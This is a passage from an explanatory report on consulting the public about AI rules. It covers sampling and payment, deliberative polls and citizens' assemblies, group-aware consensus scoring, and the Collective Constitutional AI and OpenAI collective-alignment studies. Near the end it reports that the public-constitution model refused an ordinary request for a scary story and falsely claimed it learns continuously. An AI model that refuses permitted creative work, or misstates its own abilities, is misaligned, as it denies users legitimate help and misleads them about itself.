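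Organisers can also combine the two approaches.

**Oversampling** means recruiting more members of a small group than its share of the population. Pew invited every non-Hispanic Asian adult on its panel to the June survey, then weighted them back to their true share for the national results. Oversampling makes the group's own result much more precise, but the weighting dilutes the group's views again in the overall result. With 384 people with speech impairments in the sample, the hospital would know their views to within about 5 points, but the town's approval would still be 69.3%. Oversampling therefore helps only if the organiser reports the group's result separately and takes it seriously.

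Finding the group need not be expensive. At $8 an hour, asking 38,400 members of an online panel a one-minute screening question would cost about $5,100 in pay. But people soon learn which answer gets them into a paid survey, so when a group is rare, people who falsely claim to belong can outnumber real members. A clinic or patients' association can find real members more reliably, though mostly those who already have some contact with it.

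**Separate panels** let the people most affected speak without being outnumbered. Those people could meet first to list the failures they know about and draft possible remedies, and a random panel could then choose among the remedies. Otherwise, the random panel would discuss a list that the hospital had written. If the panels disagree, the hospital should publish both results and explain which it followed.

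A **veto** gives the affected group power over the outcome. Bondre argues that participation remains superficial until communities can change a technology fundamentally or stop it. But stopping it can hurt other people. A veto works best where the harm falls almost entirely on the group that holds it and the alternative is tolerable for everyone else. People with speech impairments could have a veto over the voice system's use on them, since a nurse can take their symptoms instead. They shouldn't be able to block the whole tool if it finds heart attacks sooner. A Senate candidate shouldn't have a veto over what a chatbot says about her, because voters need to hear some things she doesn't want them to hear.

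### How AI projects find their participants

Most AI projects don't recruit as systematically as either side of this dispute would like. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, studied recruitment in 37 projects that involved outsiders in AI development, and interviewed five researchers about their experience. Twenty-two projects recruited through organisations such as charities, universities and employers, 17 through media and online platforms, 10 through personal networks and 6 through events, and many used more than one route. Researchers started the recruitment in 24 projects, and participants did in only 5.

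People subject to a system's decisions took part in 14 of the 37 projects. Intended users took part in 24, and people who supplied or labelled data took part in 23. One project left patients out because its tool was for health-care workers and patients were less directly connected to it. A hospital could easily make the same choice about triage software, even though the software ranks patients.

All five interviewees relied heavily on people they already knew. Cold calls had mixed results, and one researcher described a colleague who had emailed dozens of local nonprofits without starting any collaboration. Another made cold calls anyway, because staying with her own contacts meant "talking to the same people with the same interests". Communities sometimes refused because they remembered how a university had treated them before. One interviewee had left out a group because the approvals could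 have added years to the study, and later thought that even a small, biased sample would have been better than none. That seems right if the aim is to discover problems, but such a sample couldn't have shown how common they were.

Only 17 of the 37 projects documented how they recruited every group that took part. The published papers tended to omit failed recruitment attempts, so new teams repeat them and readers can't tell who refused.

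Kim and colleagues chose the projects for variety and interviewed researchers they already knew of, but no community groups, who might explain the unanswered emails differently. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) covers more projects but has similar limits. It maps 131 participatory AI projects, of which 39 were led by communities and only 6 were public consultations. Half were in North America and Europe, but the searches were mainly in English and German, so they would probably miss a project that a village in Peru documented in Quechua.

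### Paying participants

Paying participants can keep people with spare time from filling most of the seats, but only if the payment covers what others lose or spend to take part, such as wages from a missed shift or a babysitter's fee.

Recent AI research pays participants little. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), in which workers voted on proposals for improving working life, paid $10 an hour. Participants needed a desktop computer and one continuous hour, and had to agree to come back a week later. Those conditions exclude a care worker who has only a phone and whose shifts change from week to week, although her working life may be among the most in need of improvement. The experiment with English speakers paid £9 for about 35 minutes, or roughly £15 an hour, plus a possible bonus. Commercial panels can pay much less. A sales representative told Langer that one provider recommended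 a minimum of $8 an hour, or 67 cents for a five-minute survey.

Paying people to take part doesn't help those who are ineligible. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) examined which tasks people want AI agents to do for them. The researchers began with their own contacts and, when too few replied, turned to Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. Every participant received $10, but only people who had already used AI could take part. That rule makes sense for a study of users. If the findings were used to decide how AI agents should behave, though, they would leave out people who have never used AI but have to deal with someone else's agent.

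Pew pays between $5 and $20 for the same survey, with more for groups that rarely respond. This may seem unfair to the people who get $5, but paying everyone the same would make the sample less representative. For a longer meeting, an organiser can avoid much of this apparent unfairness by paying everyone the same hourly rate and covering childcare, travel and lost wages separately. The organiser should also check whether the payment would reduce anyone's welfare benefits, since the poorest participants could otherwise lose some of their money by taking part.

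Organisations that help find participants also need to be paid. If the hospital asks a patients' association to find participants, the association's staff have to make the calls, arrange interpreters and answer questions afterwards. One of the researchers in the recruitment study said that a project's budget should cover this work as well as participants' time. Otherwise only associations with money to spare can help, and the hospital will hear mostly from their members.

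## Choosing how to ask

A hospital could ask everyone in town a one-minute question about its triage tool, or ask 40 residents to spend three weekends studying it. The survey would reach far more people, but the 40 would know much more about what they were recommending. The political scientist James Fishkin thinks choices like this involve a trilemma.

### Fishkin's trilemma

Organisers usually want a consultation to have three qualities. Equal voice means everyone's views count the same. Mass participation means a large share of the public takes part. Deliberation means people form their views under the conditions Fishkin lists in *Deliberative Democracy*: good information, good-faith discussion and a balanced account of competing arguments. A process can readily secure any two of these qualities, but not all three.

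A referendum combines equal voice with mass participation, but voters have little reason to study the question, because one vote is very unlikely to change the result. The economist Anthony Downs called this rational ignorance. A random panel that meets for a weekend combines equal voice with deliberation, but hardly anyone gets to take part. Open neighbourhood meetings could draw large numbers into a serious discussion, but people with spare time and strong opinions would be more likely to come, so their views would count for more.

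The trilemma largely disappears in a small group. An emergency department with 30 nurses can brief them all, let them talk and give each a vote. Fishkin thinks whole countries could do something similar. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes his 2004 proposal with Bruce Ackerman for a Deliberation Day, on which the entire United States would meet in small groups a few weeks before a national election. Fishkin admits that his more recent solution is elaborate and expensive, but thinks the only obstacle is a lack of political will.

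California is trying to get around the trilemma by combining two methods. In May 2026, it opened a survey on the economic effects of AI to all its residents, and it planned to hold video discussions among a random, representative group in June. The Los Angeles Times' *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?* (2026), an op-ed by someone involved in the programme, presents the two as parts of one process, but they could produce conflicting results. If the survey respondents favour taxing the AI industry and the smaller group doesn't, the state will have to decide whether to follow the larger group or the better-informed one.

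### Surveys

To run a survey, an organiser writes the questions, tests the wording, draws a sample, collects the answers and weights them. Respondents usually take five to twenty minutes. Samples of 1,000 to 2,000 people are common. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) covered 2,000 American adults in a week, with a margin of error of ±2.2 percentage points. The result is a set of percentages. Some newer surveys also let people vote on each other's statements or rank a model's answers, and AI interviewers can ask follow-up questions.

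A sample survey has only one of Fishkin's three qualities, equal voice. It lacks mass participation because 2,000 people are a tiny part of the public. But surveys are cheap and easy to repeat. They can also report results for each group separately, which answers the complaint in the op-ed on California that they flatten differences into an average. Surveys are good at finding the differences the op-ed gives as examples, such as women being more likely than men to fear economic harm from AI. However, they rarely reveal why people hold a view or what they would give up for it.

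The sponsor's framing can distort the answers. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a poll by an American advocacy group, asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, giving weapons development and blackmail as examples. Of the 2,000 adults, 63% said yes and 17% said no. The question mentions only dangers, and an optimist could agree that they are possible. To check for this, an organiser can ask half the sample whether AI could be used in beneficial ways, such as developing medicines. If most of them also say yes, the 63% is weak evidence that people expect more harm than good.

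People also form views on the spot. In surveys around Cincinnati in the 1970s, about a third of respondents gave an opinion on a "Public Affairs Act" that didn't exist. A question about how an AI agent should store its memories may be almost as unfamiliar. Organisers can spot such answers by offering a "don't know" option or asking the same people again a few weeks later. If many opinions disappear or reverse although nothing relevant has happened, they were probably never firm.

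### Deliberative polls

Fishkin's own method, the deliberative poll, gives people time to form a view before the final survey. Organisers first survey a representative sample. They invite some of the respondents to a discussion and keep others as a control group. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, discuss it in groups of about ten, and put questions to experts in a joint session. Then both groups take the survey again.

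Participants typically spend a weekend on the poll, and most polls on AI have had between 200 and 1,600 participants. Nobody has to reach agreement or write a recommendation, so the output is a set of percentages from before and after the discussions. Many recent polls have used Stanford's online platform, whose software moderates the groups by limiting each turn to 45 seconds, prompting quiet members to speak and stepping in when someone is uncivil.

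The control group matters because opinions can change between two surveys without any discussion. If P₁ and P₂ are the participants' average ratings before and after, and C₁ and C₂ are the control group's, then

effect of deliberation = (P₂ − P₁) − (C₂ − C₁).

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) compares 1,545 participants in Meta's first forum on generative AI, held in October 2023, with 1,108 controls across Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. One proposal was to let chatbots use past conversations to improve the user's experience without informing the user. American participants' average support for it fell by 0.97 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Support among the American controls also fell, by 0.37 points, so deliberation accounts for a drop of only about 0.60.

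The largest German effect is even less clear. After deliberation, participants became 0.48 points more favourable to chatbots that rely mainly on sources from the user's own country. The controls, who took no part in the discussion, became 0.53 points less favourable, which accounts for more than half of the 1.01-point effect.

Chang and colleagues compared how participants' and controls' opinions changed on 36 proposals in each of four countries, making 144 comparisons. In 30 of these, participants changed significantly more than controls, or in a different direction. Chance alone would produce about seven such results at the usual 5% threshold, so deliberation probably changed some opinions, but most comparisons showed no clear effect.

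The groups weren't perfectly matched either. Only 39% of the people Meta's organisers invited took part, and those who gave up a weekend may differ from those who didn't. In Germany, the views of participants and controls already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the discussion. Drop-out can be a bigger problem. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* reports that only 271 of the 570 people in an Indian poll's participant and control groups completed the final survey. An organiser should compare the people who stayed with those who left before trusting the result.

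The discussion taught participants something about chatbots and helped some of them form opinions. The share of American participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, or make things up, rose from 34% to 50%, though half still could not answer after a weekend on the subject. The share with no opinion on whether a chatbot with an entertaining personality should refuse questions outside that role fell from 24% to 13%.

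Some of the participants' final opinions conflict. In Brazil, 78% wanted developers to limit chatbots to friendly companionship and rule out romance, while 64% wanted users to be free to interact with chatbots in any legal way they liked. At least 42% therefore supported both, which suggests that the questions were too abstract. People can easily support both freedom and limits in general, but they have to choose between them when asked about a specific case, such as what a chatbot should do when a lonely user asks it to be his girlfriend.

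Meta chose the topic and the countries, and some of the wording in the proposals favored the company. According to the proposals, unannounced use of past conversations would "offer the best user experience", and other options would provide "the greatest potential support". But participants also received briefings with arguments on both sides, and they still turned against the unannounced use. In the United States, opposition rose from 36% to 52%.

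If a briefing is slanted, opinions should move only in the direction the sponsor would like. In a 2021 American poll on climate and energy, with 962 participants and 661 controls, deliberation had a significant effect on 22 of the 27 questions that most divided the parties. Almost all the poll's changes were towards doing more about climate change, but Democrats also became more favourable to new nuclear power plants, and most Republicans still disliked a 2050 deadline for phasing out oil and gas. This suggests that people were weighing the arguments and not just absorbing a message.

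The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises the more basic objection that if deliberation changes participants' minds, many people outside the room will disagree with the result and won't feel represented by it. Fishkin answers that the poll estimates what the whole public would think under good conditions. A company that writes a rule on this basis should still publish the figures from before the discussion, which are a better guide to how its users will react.

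### Later polls on AI and what companies did with them

*Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from the Stanford research centre CDDRL, summarises Meta's October 2024 forum, which had around 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and around 1,000 controls. Participants wanted to actively choose whether an AI agent remembers their past behaviour, rather than have it remember by default. After deliberating, fewer of them believed that AI would make people feel less lonely, whereas in the 2023 forum that belief became at least slightly more common in all four countries.

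Results can differ between countries even when the questions are the same, so averaging them can hide what people in each country think. In a forum on AI-powered wearable devices with 300 people in the United States and 250 in India, Americans consistently wanted individuals to decide how to use the devices, while Indians slightly preferred that the government set the rules for public places (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*).

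In November 2025, Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal took part in the Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents, a joint exercise with 503 participants from the United States and India. Academics and civil-society groups checked the briefing for balance. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but became more open to these uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing.

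The companies' public responses were general. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the results highlighted the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which Cohere already focused on. Rob Sherman, a vice-president at Meta, said the forum showed how companies and researchers could work together. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* calls public consultation an important step towards understanding what people expect. None of these statements mentions a product or rule that a company changed.

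The findings were also easy to accept, since few companies would object in principle to asking for approval. A harder question would include the drawbacks of asking for approval. For example, should an agent that buys groceries ask before every purchase, or only before spending more than $50? An engineer could use the answer to decide what to build, and some companies might not like it.

Stanford's October 2025 national deliberation on AI policy used more concrete material. Its 202 American participants discussed proposals from the Colorado Consumer AI Act, which covers algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as work, health care and housing. Another 52 people from Colorado took part, and the control groups had 273 and 67 members, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*.

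Such small groups can reveal only large effects. By the simple formula for sampling error, support among the Colorado participants would have to differ from support in their control group by about 18 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. For the national groups, the threshold is about 9 points.

### Citizens' assemblies

A deliberative poll measures participants' opinions on proposals that other people have written. In a citizens' assembly, members chosen by lot usually write their own proposals. They learn about the subject, question experts and discuss the issues in small groups, then draft recommendations and vote on them. The final document gives their reasoning and can include options the organiser hadn't thought of.

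Snohomish County, in Washington State, held an assembly on how its local government should use AI. Forty residents met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. Together they spent more than 1,000 hours, or about 25 each. Assemblies in the OECD's study took much longer, averaging roughly 150 hours per member.

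When members of a group have to write something together, confident speakers have more influence than in a poll, where everyone answers privately at the end. *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, from the think tank Demos, describes an online deliberation on adult social care in the London borough of Camden. The organisers held part of the discussion by audio only, partly to see whether people would feel more comfortable speaking up. They didn't seem to, and several of the 41 participants said they would have preferred to see each other. Demos gives facilitators the job of making sure everyone gets a chance to speak.

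An organiser can check whether some members are dominating the discussion by measuring how long each member talks, or by comparing tables. Suppose members are randomly assigned to tables of ten, and their opinions on a proposal have a standard deviation of 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. The tables' averages should have a standard deviation of about 3/√10, or 0.95. If that figure rises to 2 after the discussion, members have moved towards others at their own table, perhaps because they followed its most persuasive speaker. Moving people between tables each day makes this less likely.

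### Co-design workshops

The members of an assembly can say what a system should do, but they rarely help build it. In a co-design workshop, a small group works directly with the designers. Participants explain how they do their work and what goes wrong, sketch or try out a prototype, and come back to test the next version. A typical project might involve 5 to 30 people for several sessions of two or three hours and produce a design or a working prototype.

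In 2019, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues described WeBuildAI, a project involving 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers deliver surplus food to organisations that feed people. The charity had to choose a recipient for each donation. A nearby organisation saved the volunteer time, but one further away might serve poorer people.

The researchers worked with donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff. Each participant saw pairs of possible recipients, with details such as travel time, local poverty and the date of the last donation, and chose which should get the food. A program estimated from these choices how much weight the person gave each factor. Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand, and then pick whichever of the two models represented them better.

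For each new donation, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients. The researchers combined the rankings with a Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher it ranks. With three recipients, a first place is worth two points, a second place one and a third place none. This invented example has three models.

| Recipient | Volunteer's model | Staff member's model | Food pantry's model | Points |
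|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: close by, in a richer area | 1st | 3rd | 3rd | 2 |
| B: further away, in a poor area | 2nd | 1st | 2nd | **4** |
| C: furthest away, with no recent donations | 3rd | 2nd | 1st | 3 |

B wins because nobody ranks it last. The real system also weighted each group's votes, using weights set by the participants, who gave the charity's staff the most. Unlike a chatbot's reward model, this system kept each person's preferences separate until the vote.

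The researchers tested the combined algorithm on the charity's past donations. It sent more food to poorer areas than the staff had, without making the trips longer. The simulation also revealed the staff's habits, but it couldn't show whether every organisation would have accepted the food.

The trilemma is mildest in projects like this, because most of the groups involved can attend the workshop. Equal voice is the weak point, since organisers choose who comes. If the design works well for the people in the workshop but confuses new users, the group was too narrow. The designers' framing can also limit the result. If participants keep mentioning something that isn't on the form, such as whether a pantry has a refrigerator, the designers have left out a factor that matters.

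### Comparing the methods

The hospital should use co-design to find out how the triage tool's voice system fails people with speech impairments, because those people can test each fix. A deliberative poll in each country is a better choice for a chatbot's rule on recommending candidates, because the company already knows the main options and participants could judge real answers instead of abstract principles. If a county has no policy on AI, an assembly can help write one.

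| | Survey | Deliberative poll | Citizens' assembly | Co-design workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual number of people | 1,000–2,000 | 200–1,600 | 40–150 | 5–30 |
| Time per person | 5–20 minutes | A weekend | 25–150 hours | 5–20 hours |
| Output | Percentages | Percentages before and after discussion | Written recommendations | A design or prototype |
| Main strength | Equal voice at low cost | Equal voice and deliberation | Equal voice and longer deliberation | Detailed knowledge of one setting |
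| Main weakness | Little deliberation | Few people take part | Very few people take part | Unequal voice |
| Common failure | Sponsor's framing, or views formed on the spot | Abstract questions | Loud speakers | A narrow group |
| Sign of the failure | Answers change with the wording or from week to week | Many people support proposals that conflict | Tables drift apart, or a few people do most of the talking | New users struggle with the design |

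## Turning answers into a specification

After a consultation, someone has to turn the votes, rankings or recommendations into rules or training data for the AI. Their choices can affect the result as much as the selection of participants does. Two companies have described their process in enough detail for outsiders to examine these choices. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans write and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. In 2025, OpenAI compared its Model Spec with the preferences of about 1,000 people around the world and changed parts of it.

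### Collective Constitutional AI

For the American experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) wanted participants who matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region. But they invited only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it, because pilots without this filter attracted more spam. They didn't expect the filter to bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. That still leaves out about two adults in five, and many who had heard of ChatGPT had probably never discussed it, so at best the sample represented Americans who were already following AI.

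Participants used Polis, an open-source platform for wiki-surveys, online surveys where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements and add their own for others to vote on. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) argue in *Polis* that the platform extends deliberation beyond small groups and in-person meetings. Taiwan's government used it to consult thousands of people, and new rules on ride-sharing and financial technology followed. But people on Polis vote on each other's statements without discussing them, so it lacks much of what James Fishkin means by deliberation.

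The researchers supplied 21 statements of their own to show what a useful one looked like, and based seven of them on Anthropic's existing constitution. In pilots without these seed statements, people were often confused and proposed rules outside the scope. Participants had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense.

Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates and any that were hateful, irrelevant or impossible to understand. They also reworded some statements, expanding "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence about how the AI should treat users. They rejected as irrelevant a statement that AI should report illegal activity, because no constitution could give the model the means to do so. This makes sense for a list of training principles, but it also excludes requests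 that Anthropic could have met by changing the product.

The published figures are slightly inconsistent. Huang and colleagues report 1,002 participants, but their two opinion groups have 708 and 386 members, a total of 1,094. They also report an average of 34 votes per person, but 38,252 votes would average 38 across 1,002 people or 35 across 1,094. They released the anonymised data, so other researchers can look for the cause.

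### Group-aware consensus

To choose among the 275 statements, the researchers looked for those that people with different opinions supported. Polis arranges the votes in a table, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It then uses principal components analysis to reduce the table to a two-dimensional map, on which people who vote alike land near each other (*Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, 2023). A clustering program divides the participants into groups, and in this case it found two.

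Each statement then gets a score called group-aware consensus, which is the product of its estimated rates of agreement in the groups:

GAC = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2) × …

The score is 1 if everyone in every group agrees, and 0 if any group has nobody who agrees. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls the reasoning behind this score the "bridging hypothesis", under which an opinion counts as representative if people in distinct groups are likely to approve of it.

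Multiplying the two groups' levels of support keeps the larger group from outvoting the smaller one. Suppose 90% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one want a chatbot to name the best-matching candidate when a user asks, while 75% of each group want it to list the candidates' positions. Naming a candidate scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and listing positions wins with 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56. With groups of 708 and 386 people, a single count of all the votes would instead narrowly favour naming a candidate, by 75.9% to 75%.

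Neither of these statements would have entered the constitution. The researchers wanted it to contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as the constitution Anthropic had written, partly because their training method had worked with a document of that size. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 ideas, which put the cutoff at 0.723. They acknowledge that they had no true reference point for this threshold.

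A cutoff like this becomes stricter as the number of groups grows, because each new group multiplies the score by another number below 1.

| Number of opinion groups | Agreement each group needs for a score of 0.723 | Score if every group has 85% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 0.72 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 94% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 97% | 0.20 |

The number of groups depends on how people vote and how the analyst divides them, not just on how many people take part. But a consultation across many countries would probably contain more than two bodies of opinion. With ten groups, a rule that 85% of people in every group supported would fall far short, because multiplying the ten agreement rates gives about 0.20. An organiser can avoid this by using the geometric mean of the rates (the square root of the product for two groups, the tenth root for ten), so that 85% support in every group always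 scores 0.85.

That correction doesn't help with questions on which the groups really disagree. At a cutoff of 0.723, a statement needs at least 72.3% agreement in each of the two groups, even if the other group is unanimous. The statements that pass tend to be bland. Under the public constitution, for example, the model should choose the response with "the most good qualities" and the one that is "most acceptable".

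The seed statements show the pattern more clearly. At least nine of the 21 reappear almost word for word among the 75 final principles, including rules against racism, threats and torture. The researchers had labelled eight seeds as potentially controversial, on subjects such as free speech, marginalised communities and democracy. None of those eight appears in its original form, although one principle discourages expanding on conspiracy theories. Huang and colleagues doubt that the seeds made much difference. Nine of 75 principles is a noticeable share, although participants still had to vote for them.

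Two of the rejected seeds contradicted each other, with one putting the common good before individual rights and the other putting individual liberty before collective welfare. The case for consulting widely is strongest when people disagree about values, yet this method removes most of the disputed questions from the constitution. Those questions will still come up when people use the model, and its behaviour will then depend on something the public didn't choose.

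### Bland rules and vague rules

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested whether group-aware consensus also favours vague wording and found little evidence that it does. The assumption is plausible because people can agree on a phrase while each reads it differently.

They measure a rule's ambiguity by how much people disagree about what it permits, averaged over many cases. If x is the average judgment that the rule permits a case, from 0 to 1, the disagreement about that case is 4x(1 − x). Suppose the rule is "stay neutral about elections" and a chatbot tells a user which candidate shares more of his views. If half the raters think the rule allows this, the disagreement is 1, the maximum. If 90% think so, it is 0.36.

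Dong and colleagues applied the measure to four Polis consultations, one on ride-hailing in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria. Each had two opinion groups, and a statement's score was its agreement rate in the group that liked it less. They found that ambiguous statements did not consistently score higher. In a separate British experiment, in which an AI system drafted statements for small groups, fewer people strongly agreed with the more ambiguous statements, and ambiguity did little to win over opponents.

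The evidence from Dong and colleagues is indirect. All these analyses used language models as raters, and in the one test against human raters, the models' scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.48. Dong and colleagues also didn't study the principles from Collective Constitutional AI. But their results fit a simpler explanation for why those principles are bland, which is that the selection removes disputed content whether or not it is clearly worded. A principle can be both uncontroversial and clear, such as "The AI should always identify itself as an AI."

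Vague principles can still cause trouble when a model has to apply them. Dong and colleagues cite work by Clifford and colleagues in which different systems applying the same constitution agreed only 73% of the time. OpenAI wants rules in the Model Spec to be specific enough that one reader can write an answer that another will recognise as following or breaking them, and "most acceptable" is too vague for that.

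### Representing people from incomplete votes

If all 1,002 participants had voted on all 275 statements, they would have cast 275,550 votes. They cast 38,252, at most 14% of that number, or 13% if there were 1,094 participants. The share may be lower still, because some votes may have been on statements that the researchers later removed.

The gaps make the scores imprecise. The average statement received 139 votes, perhaps 49 of them from the smaller group. With 49 votes and 85% agreement, the margin of error is about ±10 percentage points, so chance could easily determine whether a statement near the cutoff is included.

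Missing votes also hide which opinions are held by the same people. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) treats the choice of statements as an election to a committee. If 1,000 people are choosing ten statements, any 100 who all approve of the same statement are a large enough group to deserve a place, so the final list should include something that at least one of them approves of. This standard, called justified representation, is quite weak, but picking the most popular statements can still violate it. If 51% of people support one set of statements and 49% support another, the first set can fill all ten places.

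Halpern and colleagues give an example in which an organiser must choose two of three statements. Half the voters approve only of statement A, and the other half approve of both B and C, so a fair list contains A and either B or C. But each statement has 50% approval, so the organiser can't tell which two share the same supporters unless the same people vote on at least two of them. If Polis had shown statements at random in Collective Constitutional AI, about 19 of the 1,002 participants would have voted on any given pair, and only two or three on any given set of three.

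More complicated patterns of opinion require more votes from the same people. Halpern and colleagues prove that, for lists of some lengths, the number of participants needed can grow with at least the eleventh power of the number of statements if an organiser decides in advance who will see which statements. Doubling the number of statements could then require about 2,000 times as many people.

They solve this by using earlier votes to choose which statements each new participant sees. The program keeps a provisional list and shows people that list alongside promising alternatives. It replaces a statement when doing so would improve representation, which it measures by counting a person's first approved statement on the list as 1, the second as a half and the third as a third. A statement approved by people who have nothing on the list can therefore beat a more popular one whose supporters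 already approve of others there. With this approach, the number of participants needed grows only slightly faster than the number of statements.

Those results describe worst cases, and real opinions are usually easier to represent. Halpern and colleagues tested the method on 13 Polis datasets, with missing votes filled in by statistical prediction. Choosing the most popular statements from the full set of votes met a demanding test of representation in 62% of the trials. The best adaptive method met it in 83%, using only 20 votes per person.

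Before the tests, the researchers removed every comment approved by more than 60% of people, because such comments make representation too easy and show little about where people differ. The same filter would have removed every statement in the public constitution.

Selecting statements for representation can produce rules that conflict. A fair list could include both the statement that puts the common good first and the one that puts individual liberty first, because each has many supporters. Such a list summarizes public opinion well, but one model can't follow both statements when they conflict. Someone would have to ask participants a further question, such as when each should take priority, or find a compromise for them to vote on. Researchers are trying to have AI systems write such compromises, an approach called generative social choice.

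A small organisation can often avoid missing votes. If a hospital asks 40 nurses about 30 possible rules for its triage tool, each nurse can vote on every rule in a few minutes.

### From statements to a trained model

Huang and colleagues merged overlapping statements by hand and reworded them as instructions for comparing two answers. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Three people did the merging independently and settled their differences by discussion. The principles all had the same weight, even though participants probably cared about some more than others. Nobody asked what should happen when two principles conflicted.

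The researchers counted roughly half the concepts in the public constitution as overlapping with those in Anthropic's constitution. The public version had more about objectivity and about access for people with disabilities. It was also more likely than Anthropic's to encourage good behaviour rather than discourage bad behaviour.

They then trained two models that differed only in which constitution they used. Anthropic chose models the size of Claude Instant, a small model of the time, to work quickly and stay within its computing budget. Public input evidently didn't make the model less capable. The public model scored 72.3% on a broad test of knowledge and 85.6% on school mathematics, compared with 72.4% and 85.2% for the standard model.

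The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test called BBQ, and improved most on disability. BBQ includes questions that don't give enough information for an answer, to test whether a model falls back on stereotypes. A model that tends to answer "can't tell" will do well on these, so the principles about objectivity may have helped as much as those about equality. The experiment had only one model per constitution, so it can't show which principles mattered.

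On a set of opinion-poll questions, the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less representative of every American political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give opinions. That is a reasonable result if people want a chatbot to be impartial.

Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. On a separate score, the standard model got 22 points and the public model got 0, a gap that means one model wins about 53% of comparisons. The paper calls this score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so readers can't tell which model did better on it.

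None of these tests measured how well the models followed their constitutions. The closest evidence comes from prompts that two of the researchers wrote to bring out differences. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model replied that it was real, while the standard model replied that it had no view. The public model also refused to write a very scary story about death, apparently because one of its principles favours the response that is "least scary". The people who voted for that principle may have been thinking of threatening AI rather than scary fiction.

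Another public principle favours responses that indicate learning from mistakes. When someone asked the public model whether it could learn new things, it answered that it learned and improved continuously. The standard model correctly answered that it couldn't learn from new experiences. The public constitution also has several principles about honesty, but participants never saw an answer in which the two aims conflicted. Huang and colleagues suggest that future projects show people examples of what a model does, which is roughly how OpenAI designed its process.

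### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language. They reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where the best behaviour is debatable, rather than reading the Model Spec itself. Each prompt came with four answers, three that OpenAI generated to reflect different opinions about how to respond and one from its GPT-4o model. Participants ranked the answers and gave their reasons. They also scored criteria for judging the answers and wrote some of their own.

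OpenAI then built a "Model Spec Ranker", a model that ranks the same four answers according to the Model Spec. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

If the 80% counts pairs of answers, it is less impressive than it sounds. Four answers make six pairs, and a random ranking would match a participant's on half of them on average. A participant whose ranking differed from the ranker's only in the order of the top two answers would match it on five of the six pairs, or 83%. The average could therefore be 80% even if most participants chose a different best answer from the ranker's.

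The ranker's choices are also uncertain evidence of what the Model Spec requires. OpenAI had previously trained the ranker on human preference data and acknowledges that this probably affects how it interprets the text, so some of the agreement may come from that training. OpenAI could test this by having the ranker rank the answers without the Model Spec, or with a deliberately different one, and measuring how far agreement falls.

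To turn the disagreements into proposals, OpenAI tried two approaches.

**The automated route** used a reasoning model to look for patterns in the disagreements and propose changes to the Model Spec. The ranker then applied each change, and OpenAI kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. One version read conversations in large batches and another read them one at a time, and the two produced many of the same proposals. The results depend on how a particular model interprets the text, so a change that works for one ranker might not work for another.

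In **the human-led route**, a researcher read the participants' preferences and proposed changes. A reasoning model then judged whether the participants' written reasons supported each change. The researcher noticed things the automated route missed, including that participants would want the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. But OpenAI says this route won't work well as the number of participants grows. If 100,000 people each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, reading their reasons at one minute per prompt would take about 8,000 to 33,000 hours.

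OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals. They considered safety policy, planned product changes, whether a model could reliably judge a user's intentions, and risks that aren't visible in a single answer. For example, a participant might see nothing wrong with a message that makes a political case to one particular voter, but a company also has to consider someone who requests a million such messages. Nobody had asked participants to consider use at that scale, so their rankings are weak evidence about what the rule should be.

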